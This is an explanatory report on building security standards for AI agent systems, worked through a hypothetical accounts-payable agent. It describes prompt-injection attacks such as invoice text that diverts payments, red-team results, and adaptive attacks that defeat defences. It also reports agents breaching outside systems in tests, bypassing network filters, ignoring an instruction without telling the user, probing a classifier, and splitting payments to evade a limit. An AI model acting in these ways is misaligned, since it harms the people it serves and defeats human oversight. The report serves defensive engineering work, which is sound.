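# Building engineering standards for system-level AI security over the next decade

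## What is system-level AI security, and what is a standard?

System-level AI security is protection that comes from how a whole AI agent system is designed and operated, not only from how the AI model inside it behaves. It became a pressing subject in the mid-2020s, when organisations began connecting language models to email, databases and payment systems and letting them act with little supervision. In older fields, from electrical wiring to aviation, engineers addressed comparable problems by writing standards that manufacturers can build to and inspectors can check. That work has barely begun for AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, lists immature standards among the things that make agents riskier.

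### Models, agents and agent systems

An AI model is a program that developers produce by training it on large amounts of data instead of writing out its rules. A large language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it can describe a bank transfer but cannot make one. An AI agent is a model with tools and permissions that let it act towards a goal over several steps. The agent system is the model and its surrounding software, tools, credentials, memory, data sources and operating environment.

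Usage of the term "agent" varies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical guidelines, uses a less demanding definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). An agent system needs only one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. In the notice, "AI agent" and "agentic AI" are other names for the whole system, so readers may need to check whether "agent" has that meaning in other official texts.

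Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. When a supplier's email arrives in the accounts mailbox, the agent's software copies the message and the attached invoice into the model's context, the text that the model processes at one time. The context already contains the company's instructions to match each invoice to a purchase order, check the amount and the bank details, and pay if they agree. The model responds with a request to use a tool, in this case a search of the purchase orders. The software runs the search and adds the result to the context, and the model makes its next request. This cycle repeats until the model requests a payment and the payment tool sends the money using a credential that the bank accepts. A memory file carries notes from one invoice to the next.

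*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey of threats, describes this as a continuous loop among goals, planning, memory and tools. It singles out tools because the model's output directly exercises delegated authority through them.

The loop has many trust boundaries. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, places one wherever content, authority or stored state moves between parties that have different privileges or deserve different levels of trust. The boundaries it lists closely match those in the accounts-payable agent.

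| Where trust changes hands | In the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|
| Outside content to context | A stranger's email enters the same text as the company's instructions |
| Retrieval to agent | A search returns supplier records, parts of which the suppliers wrote |
| Memory to session | A note from one invoice affects the handling of later ones |
| Agent to tool | A line of model output becomes a bank transfer |
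| Agent to runtime | Commands from the model run on the company's server |
| Agent to agent | A cash-forecasting agent relies on the first agent's list of paid invoices |
| Registry to developer | The developer installs a ready-made email connector from a public catalogue |

A boundary listed in a table protects a system only if some mechanism enforces it. On an ordinary computer, the operating system keeps each program in its own portion of memory and makes it go through the kernel, the most privileged layer of software, to reach files or the network. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that many agents like OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, lack this separation. Their model, tools, memory and file access share one trust domain, so an attacker who subverts one of them may gain access to everything the others can reach.

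The six agencies describe a case similar to the accounts-payable agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. Because every action runs under the agent's trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation detects the attack late. The fault lies in the permissions, so a better-behaved model would not have helped much. The classic remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program or agent only the access its current task needs.

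### Failure with and without an attacker

Judging whether the accounts-payable agent is secure requires a threat model, which is a statement of what needs protection, against whom, and what those attackers can do. The company needs to protect its money, its supplier records and the payment credential. The attacker is anyone who can email the accounts mailbox. That person can write anything in a message or an attachment, but cannot alter the model or break into the payment server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, assumes the same kind of attacker, one who influences the documents, web pages or tool outputs that an agent encounters and needs no access to the model's internals.

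The obvious attack here is prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the model reads so that it follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for a security framework, describes an attacker who sends a legitimate-looking invoice containing a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. The assistant passes on the altered number, and the money goes to the wrong account. Staff could catch the change by checking the details, but a company that processes invoices in bulk cannot guarantee that they will.

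That case is hypothetical, but one experiment comes close to it. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a paper on defences, reports that on one simulated banking task, an ordinary-looking invoice with an added request misled all four of the models that human attackers had targeted. The paper suggests that the disguise works because the malicious request resembles the normal follow-up to a document. A single task cannot establish how often the attack would succeed in a real accounts department, but it shows that the attack needs no technical trickery.

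An agent can defeat a control even when there is no attacker. A control is a specific technical or organisational safeguard that a standard can require, such as a limit on what the agent may pay without the finance manager's approval. For example, the manager tells the agent to clear every overdue invoice by the end of the month. One genuine invoice exceeds the limit, and the manager is on leave. The agent splits the bill into two payments, each below the limit, and reports that the backlog is gone.

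The usual name for this is specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that goes against the goal's purpose. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid reboots. NIST lists the danger from uncompromised models as a separate category, alongside adversarial attacks and planted backdoors.

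A document on incident response that NIST and two other US agencies published on 16 October 2026 draws the line more sharply. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's controls. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", but the term does not imply superhuman ability. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that an executive order of September 2026 required federal agencies to use it for AI. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the document's examples include unauthorised financial transactions, but that actions resulting from a prompt injection count as instructed and do not by themselves make a control incident. On that definition, the split payment could qualify and the diverted payment would not, although the company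 authorised neither. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a similar division in its main guide to incident response, with one part for cyber security incidents and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

AI systems have failed without an attacker, though most known cases come from developers' own tests. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of Mitiga, which sells security products, counts roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed these accounts between July and October 2026. The count doesn't measure how often a finance agent exceeds its authority in daily use.

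Incident responders need to know the cause of a failure because it determines what they have to repair, but someone writing a security requirement can often ignore it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets the objective as preventing prohibited actions regardless of their cause, and holds that a prohibited action blocked before execution is not a security violation. Suppose the payment tool refuses any account that an employee has not approved, and adds up all payments against one invoice before it applies the limit. These rules stop both failures without anyone having to work out why the model made the request. But the second rule helps only if somebody thought to write it. The paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what people intended, and describes that gap as an open research problem.

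### What a standard is

A standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements or guidance. Following it is voluntary unless a law, contract or buyer requires it. Standards bodies draft and approve standards through a set procedure. Besides NIST, the relevant bodies include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the European body ETSI, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical rules of the internet.

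In ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming compliance has to meet, and "should" marks a recommendation. For example, a standard might say, "The payment tool shall refuse any account that an employee has not approved." If it said "should" instead, a company could leave out the safeguard and still claim to comply.

Requirements also differ in whether they apply to an organisation's processes or to the product. A process requirement might be that the company shall review the agent's permissions every three months, and a product requirement might be that the agent system shall refuse payments above a set limit. ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known international standard for information security, sets process requirements for how an organisation manages its security, so a company can hold a valid 27001 certificate and still run an agent that pays the wrong account.

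A standard can also either prescribe means or require results. "The credential shall sit on a separate server" prescribes a means. An inspector can check it in an afternoon, but it may stop being useful when the technology changes. "No text in an email shall cause a payment to an unapproved account" requires a result and lets engineers choose how to achieve it. This kind of requirement is much harder to verify by testing, since nobody can try every possible email.

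Guidance, regulation and certification each differ from a standard. Guidance is advice, so nobody can formally fail to comply with it. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying suppliers hardly fits that description, but the advice alone does not stop a company from deploying an agent with authority to do it. Regulation is law, which a public authority enforces with penalties, and a regulator can use a standard by citing it. Certification is an independent body's written statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. It is one form of conformity assessment, the process of judging compliance, which also includes testing, inspection and audit.

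NIST's October document is voluntary and expressly states that it is not legal guidance. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review nevertheless predicts that its practices will become the benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably.

### What a security standard has to settle

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda that draws on a ranking by invited experts, reduce the task of writing a security standard to three questions:

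- Which critical components need protection?
- What threats do they face?
- What protection is adequate for each component in its context?

The list of parts and the threat model largely answer the first two questions for the accounts-payable agent. Adequacy is the hard one, and Gekker and colleagues treat it as a research problem. They want to replace instructions to "adequately protect" something with requirements that an outsider can measure, such as how quickly a monitor detects an attack and how often it raises a false alarm. Several contributors work for companies that sell AI security assessment or agent monitoring, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge their markets. The case for more auditing might depend on that commercial interest, but the three questions do not.

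Standards writers can start from established cyber security principles. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents to NIST that these principles remain relevant to agents but need adaptation.

Many published standards have little effect on what companies build, so publishing a document that answers all three questions would be a modest achievement. A standard for agent systems counts as established only when five things exist together, and the question for the next decade is whether they will by the mid-2030s. A standard can pass this test even if fraud against agents continues.

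1. Agreed requirements. A recognised standards body has published "shall" clauses for agent systems, and competing vendors and their customers refer to the same ones.
2. Repeatable tests. Two laboratories that examine the same version of the accounts-payable agent, in the same configuration, reach the same verdict.
3. Competent assessors. Enough organisations independent of the vendors can carry out those tests, and somebody has checked that they know how.
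4. Something that compels or rewards compliance. This could be a law, a purchasing rule, a contract term or an insurance price, so long as a vendor that ignores the standard loses business or breaks a rule.
5. A working revision process. When a new kind of invoice attack defeats a required control, the standards body changes the requirement, and the change reaches agents already in use while the attack still matters.

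## Why not rely on the model alone?

If models reliably ignored hostile text, a standard for agent systems could consist of a test for the model, a pass mark, and ordinary security requirements for the surrounding software. But this is difficult because of how models take in text. A well-built database interface keeps commands and data apart, so if a supplier types a command into the "name" field, it is simply stored as a name. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that agents lack this separation because natural language carries the data, the instructions and the messages between components. The accounts-payable agent's model therefore has to determine which sentences in its context to follow. Developers train models to do this better, and by mid-2026 some models had improved a great deal.

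### Attacks on the models

Much of the public evidence comes from competitions in which people try to hijack agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on 22 models and more than 60,000 policy violations. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a later competition, which the security firm Gray Swan hosted with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The paper's co-authors include staff of several AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST.

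Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent a harmless task and gave the attacker one place to put text, such as an email, a code comment or a web page. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and a hostile marketing email leads the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

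Attempts to hijack Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time, and those against Moonshot's Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were 1.3%, 1.0% and 0.5%. Failure rates are higher when counted by scenario. In the main rounds, Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37. Agents that call tools, as the accounts-payable agent does, were the easiest to hijack, with 4.82% of attempts succeeding across all models, compared with 2.51% for coding agents. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, so attackers continued to benefit from trying again.

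Attacks that work on one model also often work on others. A single template, with minor wording changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. When the researchers replayed the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. An attacker who gets past the strongest model can therefore probably use the same attack on weaker ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that robustness did not rise uniformly with capability, so a buyer cannot assume that a more capable model is safer.

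These rates do not estimate everyday risk. Participants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while a stranger emailing an accounts department would have to guess. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in a single turn. But the bound depends on who is attacking. OpenAI later tested GPT-Red, its automated attacker, against GPT-5.1 in a replica of the competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

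### Attacks on the defences

Developers can add defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack software not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks with a large amount of computing power. In these attacks, a program or a person proposes a text, scores how close it came to working, and revises the promising versions.

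Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time:

- Two defences mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request, so that the model keeps to its task. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%.
- One model had training against injections. Its failure rate went from 2% to 96%.
- Four detectors screen text for signs of an attack. Three missed more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth missed 71%.
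- One defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and looks for repeated tool calls. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this method and 95% with it.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could break each defence, and deliberately did not consider the cost. A fraudster with a small budget might give up, and they accept that detectors stop unsophisticated attacks. Their results also cover less than the paper's title might suggest, because all 12 defences depend on how a model responds to text and none limits what the agent can do. They did not test, for example, a payment tool that rejects unapproved accounts.

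### The gains of 2026

The best figures from 2026 are far better. In July, Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model, for Claude Opus 5. On a Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports tests with adaptive attackers, and cites Nasr and colleagues on why fixed tests mislead. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did. All the figures are for models using extended reasoning.

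| Setting | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Operating a computer screen, 200 attempts | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Web browser, 10 attempts | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on Opus 5 having no failures in the browser test. That result was for the whole system, which included two safeguards Anthropic had added, one that inspects incoming content for injections and another that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without them, Opus 5 failed in 11 scenarios. Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, failed in 71 scenarios without the safeguards and in none with them. Yet Mythos 5 on its own gave in to only 0.45% of attempts in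 the coding test, so a good result in one setting did not carry over to another.

There is reason for some caution even about the zero. Both safeguards resemble the detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated, and the attackers had only ten attempts per scenario. In the coding test, the attacking software had practised on earlier models, not Opus 5. Anthropic was still setting up the public bounty in which outsiders would attack Opus 5 directly.

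Different tests can also rank the same models differently, so a company's choice of model may depend on which test it reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own results for its three GPT-5.6 models. Sol, the most capable, failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat. When attacks arrived through tools or outside content, the average failure rates were 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The Gray Swan results in Anthropic's card rank the three in the opposite order, with Luna the weakest at 43.9% within 15 attempts.

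A low success rate means an attacker needs more skill or more attempts, and Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. But the rate depends on the attacker. In the public competition, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a benchmark of very strong attacks, 4.7% of single attempts against the same model succeeded, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. Even a low rate lets some attacks through when there are many attempts. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.2% of single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If that rate carried over to real invoices, which nobody has shown, a thousand hostile invoices would produce about two diverted payments.

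### When agents reached outside systems

All of these tests involved an attacker. In several incidents in 2026, AI developers' own agents reached systems outside their tests, and the model was only one of the things that failed.

In the largest incident, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills in July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

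Breaking into Hugging Face to understand a test was a failure of the model. But agents that were meant to be isolated could also communicate, a failure of configuration, and reach a third party's servers, a failure of network limits. Supervision was slow too. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

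Configuration played a larger part in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three models broke into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. One of the models published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. A model in a hacking test is supposed to attack something, so we can infer little about its judgement from its willingness to attack. We might still want it to notice that the target was real and stop, but whoever set up the test should not have depended on that.

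Network limits failed again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent in it got past a filter on internet addresses and sent queries to an outside chatbot.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 describes something close to a controlled comparison. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had exploited a weakness in some training environments to get around network restrictions. An unfinished version of Opus 5 later tried a similar method to search the web from inside a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. The request failed because this sandbox did not have the weakness. The two models behaved similarly, and the outcomes differed because of the network.

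The card also describes a model breaking a restriction that existed only as an instruction. A nearly finished version of Opus 5 was clearly told not to use command-line tools to fetch web pages. It used one anyway, after reasoning its way around the rule, and did not tell the user. Anthropic found attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the internal outputs it monitored, but the model could break this rule because the software did not block it from fetching pages that way.

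### What outer controls cost and miss

Restrictions outside the model have drawbacks. Opus 5's reasoning included the plausible objection that the rule on fetching pages would leave it unable to answer questions about many websites. In another case on the card, a classifier wrongly blocked a legitimate code change. The model then ran the classifier to find out what had triggered it, and worked around the problem. A false alarm wastes the user's time, and this one also prompted the agent to probe the safeguard. In the accounts department, a list of approved bank accounts requires an employee to check every new supplier. If the agent also needs approval for each routine payment, it may save the company very little.

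Outer controls also cannot supply judgement. Dziemian and colleagues designed their harmful actions to resemble the agent's ordinary work. An agent that sorts email must be able to mark messages as read, so no permission setting would have prevented the missed contract deadline. The accounts-payable agent could also pay an approved supplier for goods that never arrived. The payment tool would allow this because the account is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit. Only a model or person that noticed the missing delivery record would stop the payment.

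Better models and better systems therefore protect against different failures, although they overlap.

| Failure | What a better model contributes | What controls outside the model contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text requests payment to an unapproved account | Makes success rarer, by an amount that depends on the attacker and the setting | Refuse the payment every time, provided the attacker cannot change the approved list |
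| Hidden text requests something the agent is allowed to do | Provides most of the protection | Limit the damage and keep a record |
| The agent exceeds its authority to finish a task | Makes this rarer | Stop the cases for which somebody wrote a rule |
| A test or deployment connects to the wrong systems | May notice and stop, but nobody should count on it | Block the connection |
| Harm goes unnoticed | Reports its own actions honestly, unless an attacker has hijacked it | Raise alerts from logs that the agent cannot edit |

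How much a system must rely on its outer controls depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, agrees that training has made attacks much harder. Even after 6,000 attempts on one system failed, he advised against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage. A company may never recover a payment sent to a fraudster, so the approved list and the payment limit have to work even when an attack on the model succeeds.

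## What protections can be built around the model?

An approved list of bank accounts protects the company only if software outside the model checks every payment against it. Engineers can build many protections on this principle. Some, such as short-lived credentials, are long established, while researchers developed others for agents in 2025 and 2026. All rest on assumptions, and several reduce how much useful work the agent completes.

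### A credential for each task

If the accounts-payable agent signs in with the finance manager's password, it can do anything the manager can do, and the bank's records will show the manager as the payer. Delegated identity avoids this. The agent has a credential of its own, and for each task it obtains a token, a small piece of signed data that grants narrow rights for a few minutes. One exchange might go as follows:

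1. The finance manager signs in and authorises the agent to pay matched invoices of up to $10,000. The company's authorisation server, which issues credentials, stores this delegation.
2. An invoice for $4,200 arrives and matches a purchase order. The agent's software sends the server proof of the agent's identity and a reference to the manager's delegation, and asks for permission to make one payment.
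3. The server confirms that the delegation is still in force and looks up the supplier's account. It issues a token that names the manager as the person represented, the agent as the actor and the payment service as the only place where the token works. The token permits one payment of $4,200 to that account and expires after five minutes.
4. The agent's software attaches the token to the payment request. The model never sees the token, so injected text cannot make the model reveal it.
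5. The payment service checks the signature, the expiry time and the limits. It then makes the payment and records both names.

The IETF standardised the general form of this exchange for web services in 2020, and NIST has since issued ten principles on agent identity. Someone who steals the token can trigger only the one payment it describes, and an investigator can trace every payment to a person. Both properties depend on the server keeping its signing key secret and the payment service checking every field in the token.

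A valid token does not make the payment correct. If the server took the account number from the agent's request instead of the supplier's record, an invoice containing injected instructions could lead the genuine agent to request and receive a token for paying the attacker. Security engineers call a program tricked into misusing its authority a confused deputy. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) points out that an injected agent re-creates this old problem. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions the agent may take.

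*Bounded Agents* (2026), which tested limits on delegated authority, found that in 78% of the remaining failures, the attack used the same type of action as the legitimate task. For example, paying a fraudster is the same type of action as paying a supplier, so something has to check details such as the recipient.

### Rules enforced by ordinary code

The usual mechanism for this is a reference monitor, a small program that every action must pass through and that the agent cannot change. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that intercepts each tool call and identifies who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. It refuses the call if no rule permits it or if an error occurs. In preliminary measurements on one machine, each check took less than 10 milliseconds.

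For the accounts-payable agent, the monitor could enforce four rules:

- The receiving account is on the approved list.
- The payment cites an open purchase order.
- All payments against that order together come to no more than its value.
- If they come to more than the agent's limit, the finance manager has approved them.

No payment that breaks these rules can then leave the company, whatever the model outputs. This assumes that every route to the bank runs through the monitor, that attackers cannot edit the list or the rules, and that the code is correct.

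Writing code that correctly checks an agent's tool calls is harder than it sounds. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 working attack variants, some of which hid an extra recipient in a list or used an address whose ending resembled an approved one. A monitor that checked only which tool the agent was using would have let 27 of them through. Simple checks on the details of each call let through 18, and more careful checks let through 6. A monitor that tied each permission to the current task let through 1. A company could therefore comply with a clause such as "the payment tool shall check the recipient" and still miss more than half of these variants.

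Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the strictest monitor with two small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of attack episodes, and the monitor let 1.3% of the attacks through. For the other model, the rates were 84% and 7.7%. The attacks were static, so these rates may not hold against adaptive attackers.

Much of the other evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, and 629 test cases that contain injections. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites revised results for Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about tools and their inputs. Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. It lowered task completion from 79.4% to 76.3% when there were no attacks but raised it from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack, presumably because the agent can continue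 its work once an injection is blocked.

The company can write the accounts-payable rules in advance because the agent has one job. A general-purpose assistant is harder to constrain. It should send money if the user has asked it to refund a customer, but not if the user has asked for a summary of the inbox. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate model to write a new policy for each task. That model reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker's email cannot influence the policy. The policy can also refer to earlier steps. It might require the agent to read an invoice, find the matching purchase order, and then pay only the amount in that order.

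To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker completely controlled the agent, and checked whether each policy would permit any sequence of actions that achieved the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as a list of permitted tools did. Task completion stayed within a few percentage points of an unconstrained agent's.

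These results assume that the user sent the request and that the tools behave as documented. A vague request also produces a broad policy. If the manager writes only "clear every overdue invoice by the end of the month", the policy might well permit the split payment.

Defences tend to reduce task completion more when the agent must adapt its plan as it works. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of such open-ended tasks, found that every defence it tested on GPT-4o sharply reduced task completion. *Kairos* (2026), which enforces rules at the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, did better on the same benchmark. It reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, and without attacks the agent completed 51.7% of tasks, compared with 53.3% undefended. Under attack, however, the agent completed only 37.1%, compared with 55.5% undefended. An attacker who cannot steal a payment may still be able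 to stop the agent from paying anyone, and rules about forbidden actions do not prevent that.

### Tracking where data came from

A monitor can check the account number in a payment request but not where the agent got it. Information-flow control tracks where data came from by attaching a label to every piece of it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) explains that the simplest scheme has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and that anything derived from both kinds of data is labeled untrusted. Other labels can record who may read a document, which helps prevent leaks.

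In the accounts department, a supplier's email starts out labelled untrusted, and the approved account list is labelled trusted. The payment tool accepts only account numbers labelled trusted. If hidden text in an invoice substitutes the attacker's account, the new number is labelled untrusted and the tool rejects it. The defence does not depend on recognising the text as an attack, so clever wording does not help the attacker.

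The drawback is that once the model has read the email, anything it writes might reflect what the email said. Its whole context becomes untrusted, and it can no longer pay anyone. Willison proposed a remedy in 2023 that uses two models. One plans and has tools but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops this idea into a system with three main parts:

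- The planner is a model that sees the company's instructions and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program for the task before anyone opens the invoice.
- The quarantined reader is a model without tools. It extracts values from the invoice when the program calls for them.
- The interpreter is ordinary software. It runs the program, carries the labels along, and checks a policy before each tool call.

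For one invoice, the program might look like this:

```
text    = read_attachment(email)
fields  = reader("order number and amount", text)
order   = find_order(fields.number)
account = approved_account(order.supplier)
if fields.amount == order.amount:
    pay(account, order.amount)
```

The planner finishes before the invoice is read, so text hidden in the invoice cannot add a step to the plan. That text can still cause the reader to return a false amount or order number, but those values carry the untrusted label.

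Even this short program shows how such systems can block legitimate work. The order number comes from the supplier, so strict tracking treats everything the program looks up with it as untrusted, including the account, and blocks the payment even though the invoice is genuine. To allow the payment, someone has to declare that a record from the company's own ledger is trusted whatever number the program used to find it, which is called endorsement. Endorsement is reasonable here because an attacker could at most choose which genuine order the company pays, but an assessor would need to examine every such exception.

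Estimates of how much work CaMeL prevents differ widely. Aljumaily and colleagues cite the results from CaMeL's own paper. *AgentSys* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026), which present rival systems, report new runs of CaMeL on AgentDojo, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a run on the banking tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

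| Evaluation | Comparison | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's own paper | 84% with no defence | 77% |
| *AgentSys*, using GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% with no defence | 30.0% |
| *SecureClaw* | 60.8% with SecureClaw | 29.9% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking only | 66.7% and 70.8% for two models, with CaMeL's policies off | 37.5% for both, with policies on |

No attack succeeded in any of the three reruns when the policies were on. The differences in completed tasks have several possible causes. The evaluations used different models, and the banking test has only 16 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 27 percentage points. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also points out that the planner has to know the format of every tool's output in advance, and that AgentDojo's standard descriptions omit it. A rerun without this information would understate what CaMeL can do. A company would therefore have to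 measure how much CaMeL reduces task completion on its own tasks.

These designs also vary in how much computation they need. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied two of them to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and measured their use of tokens, the units of text that models process. The CaMeL-style design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The other, based on Microsoft's FIDES, used 29.6 times as many because it called the planner again at every step with the full history. FIDES lets its planner look at untrusted content if necessary, but this restricts what the agent can do afterwards. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reported only a modest loss in completed tasks.

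The guarantee also holds only where the tracking works. Garby and colleagues found that when CaMeL inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, it treated the result as trusted, so an account number could lose its untrusted label. They built an alternative agent, Randori, on software whose security properties they had established with a computer-checked proof. Its planner may mark particular data as trusted in advance. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, and across three models it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

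Labels also need to persist between sessions. *SPA* (2026) addresses agents that keep memories or files between requests, since an attack can lie dormant in what they store. If the accounts-payable agent reads in an email on Monday that a supplier has new bank details and saves a note of it, that note must still be labeled untrusted on Friday.

Both successful attacks on Randori exploited the same task, in which a user asks the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions. The attacker replaced the file with a different payment request. The same case defeated CaMeL in its original evaluation, and CaMeL's developers treat it as outside their threat model. Labels cannot help much when the user has asked the agent to follow the file's instructions.

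The accounts-payable agent is better placed because it can compare an invoice with the company's own records. But it could still pay for undelivered goods unless a rule also requires it to check the delivery record.

### Simpler designs

Companies can get some of this protection without tracking labels through a whole program. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

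| Pattern | In the accounts-payable agent | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a clerk's request into one of a few fixed commands and never sees the results | The agent cannot interpret invoices |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it opens the email | The email can still change the account or amount in a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each invoice and returns only an order number and an amount | An invoice can still misstate its own figures |
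| Dual model | The planner passes invoice details between tools without seeing them | The details may be false |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | The program may pass false details to a permitted action |
| Context minimisation | The software turns a supplier's question into a database search, then removes the question before the model writes a reply | The question still shapes the search |

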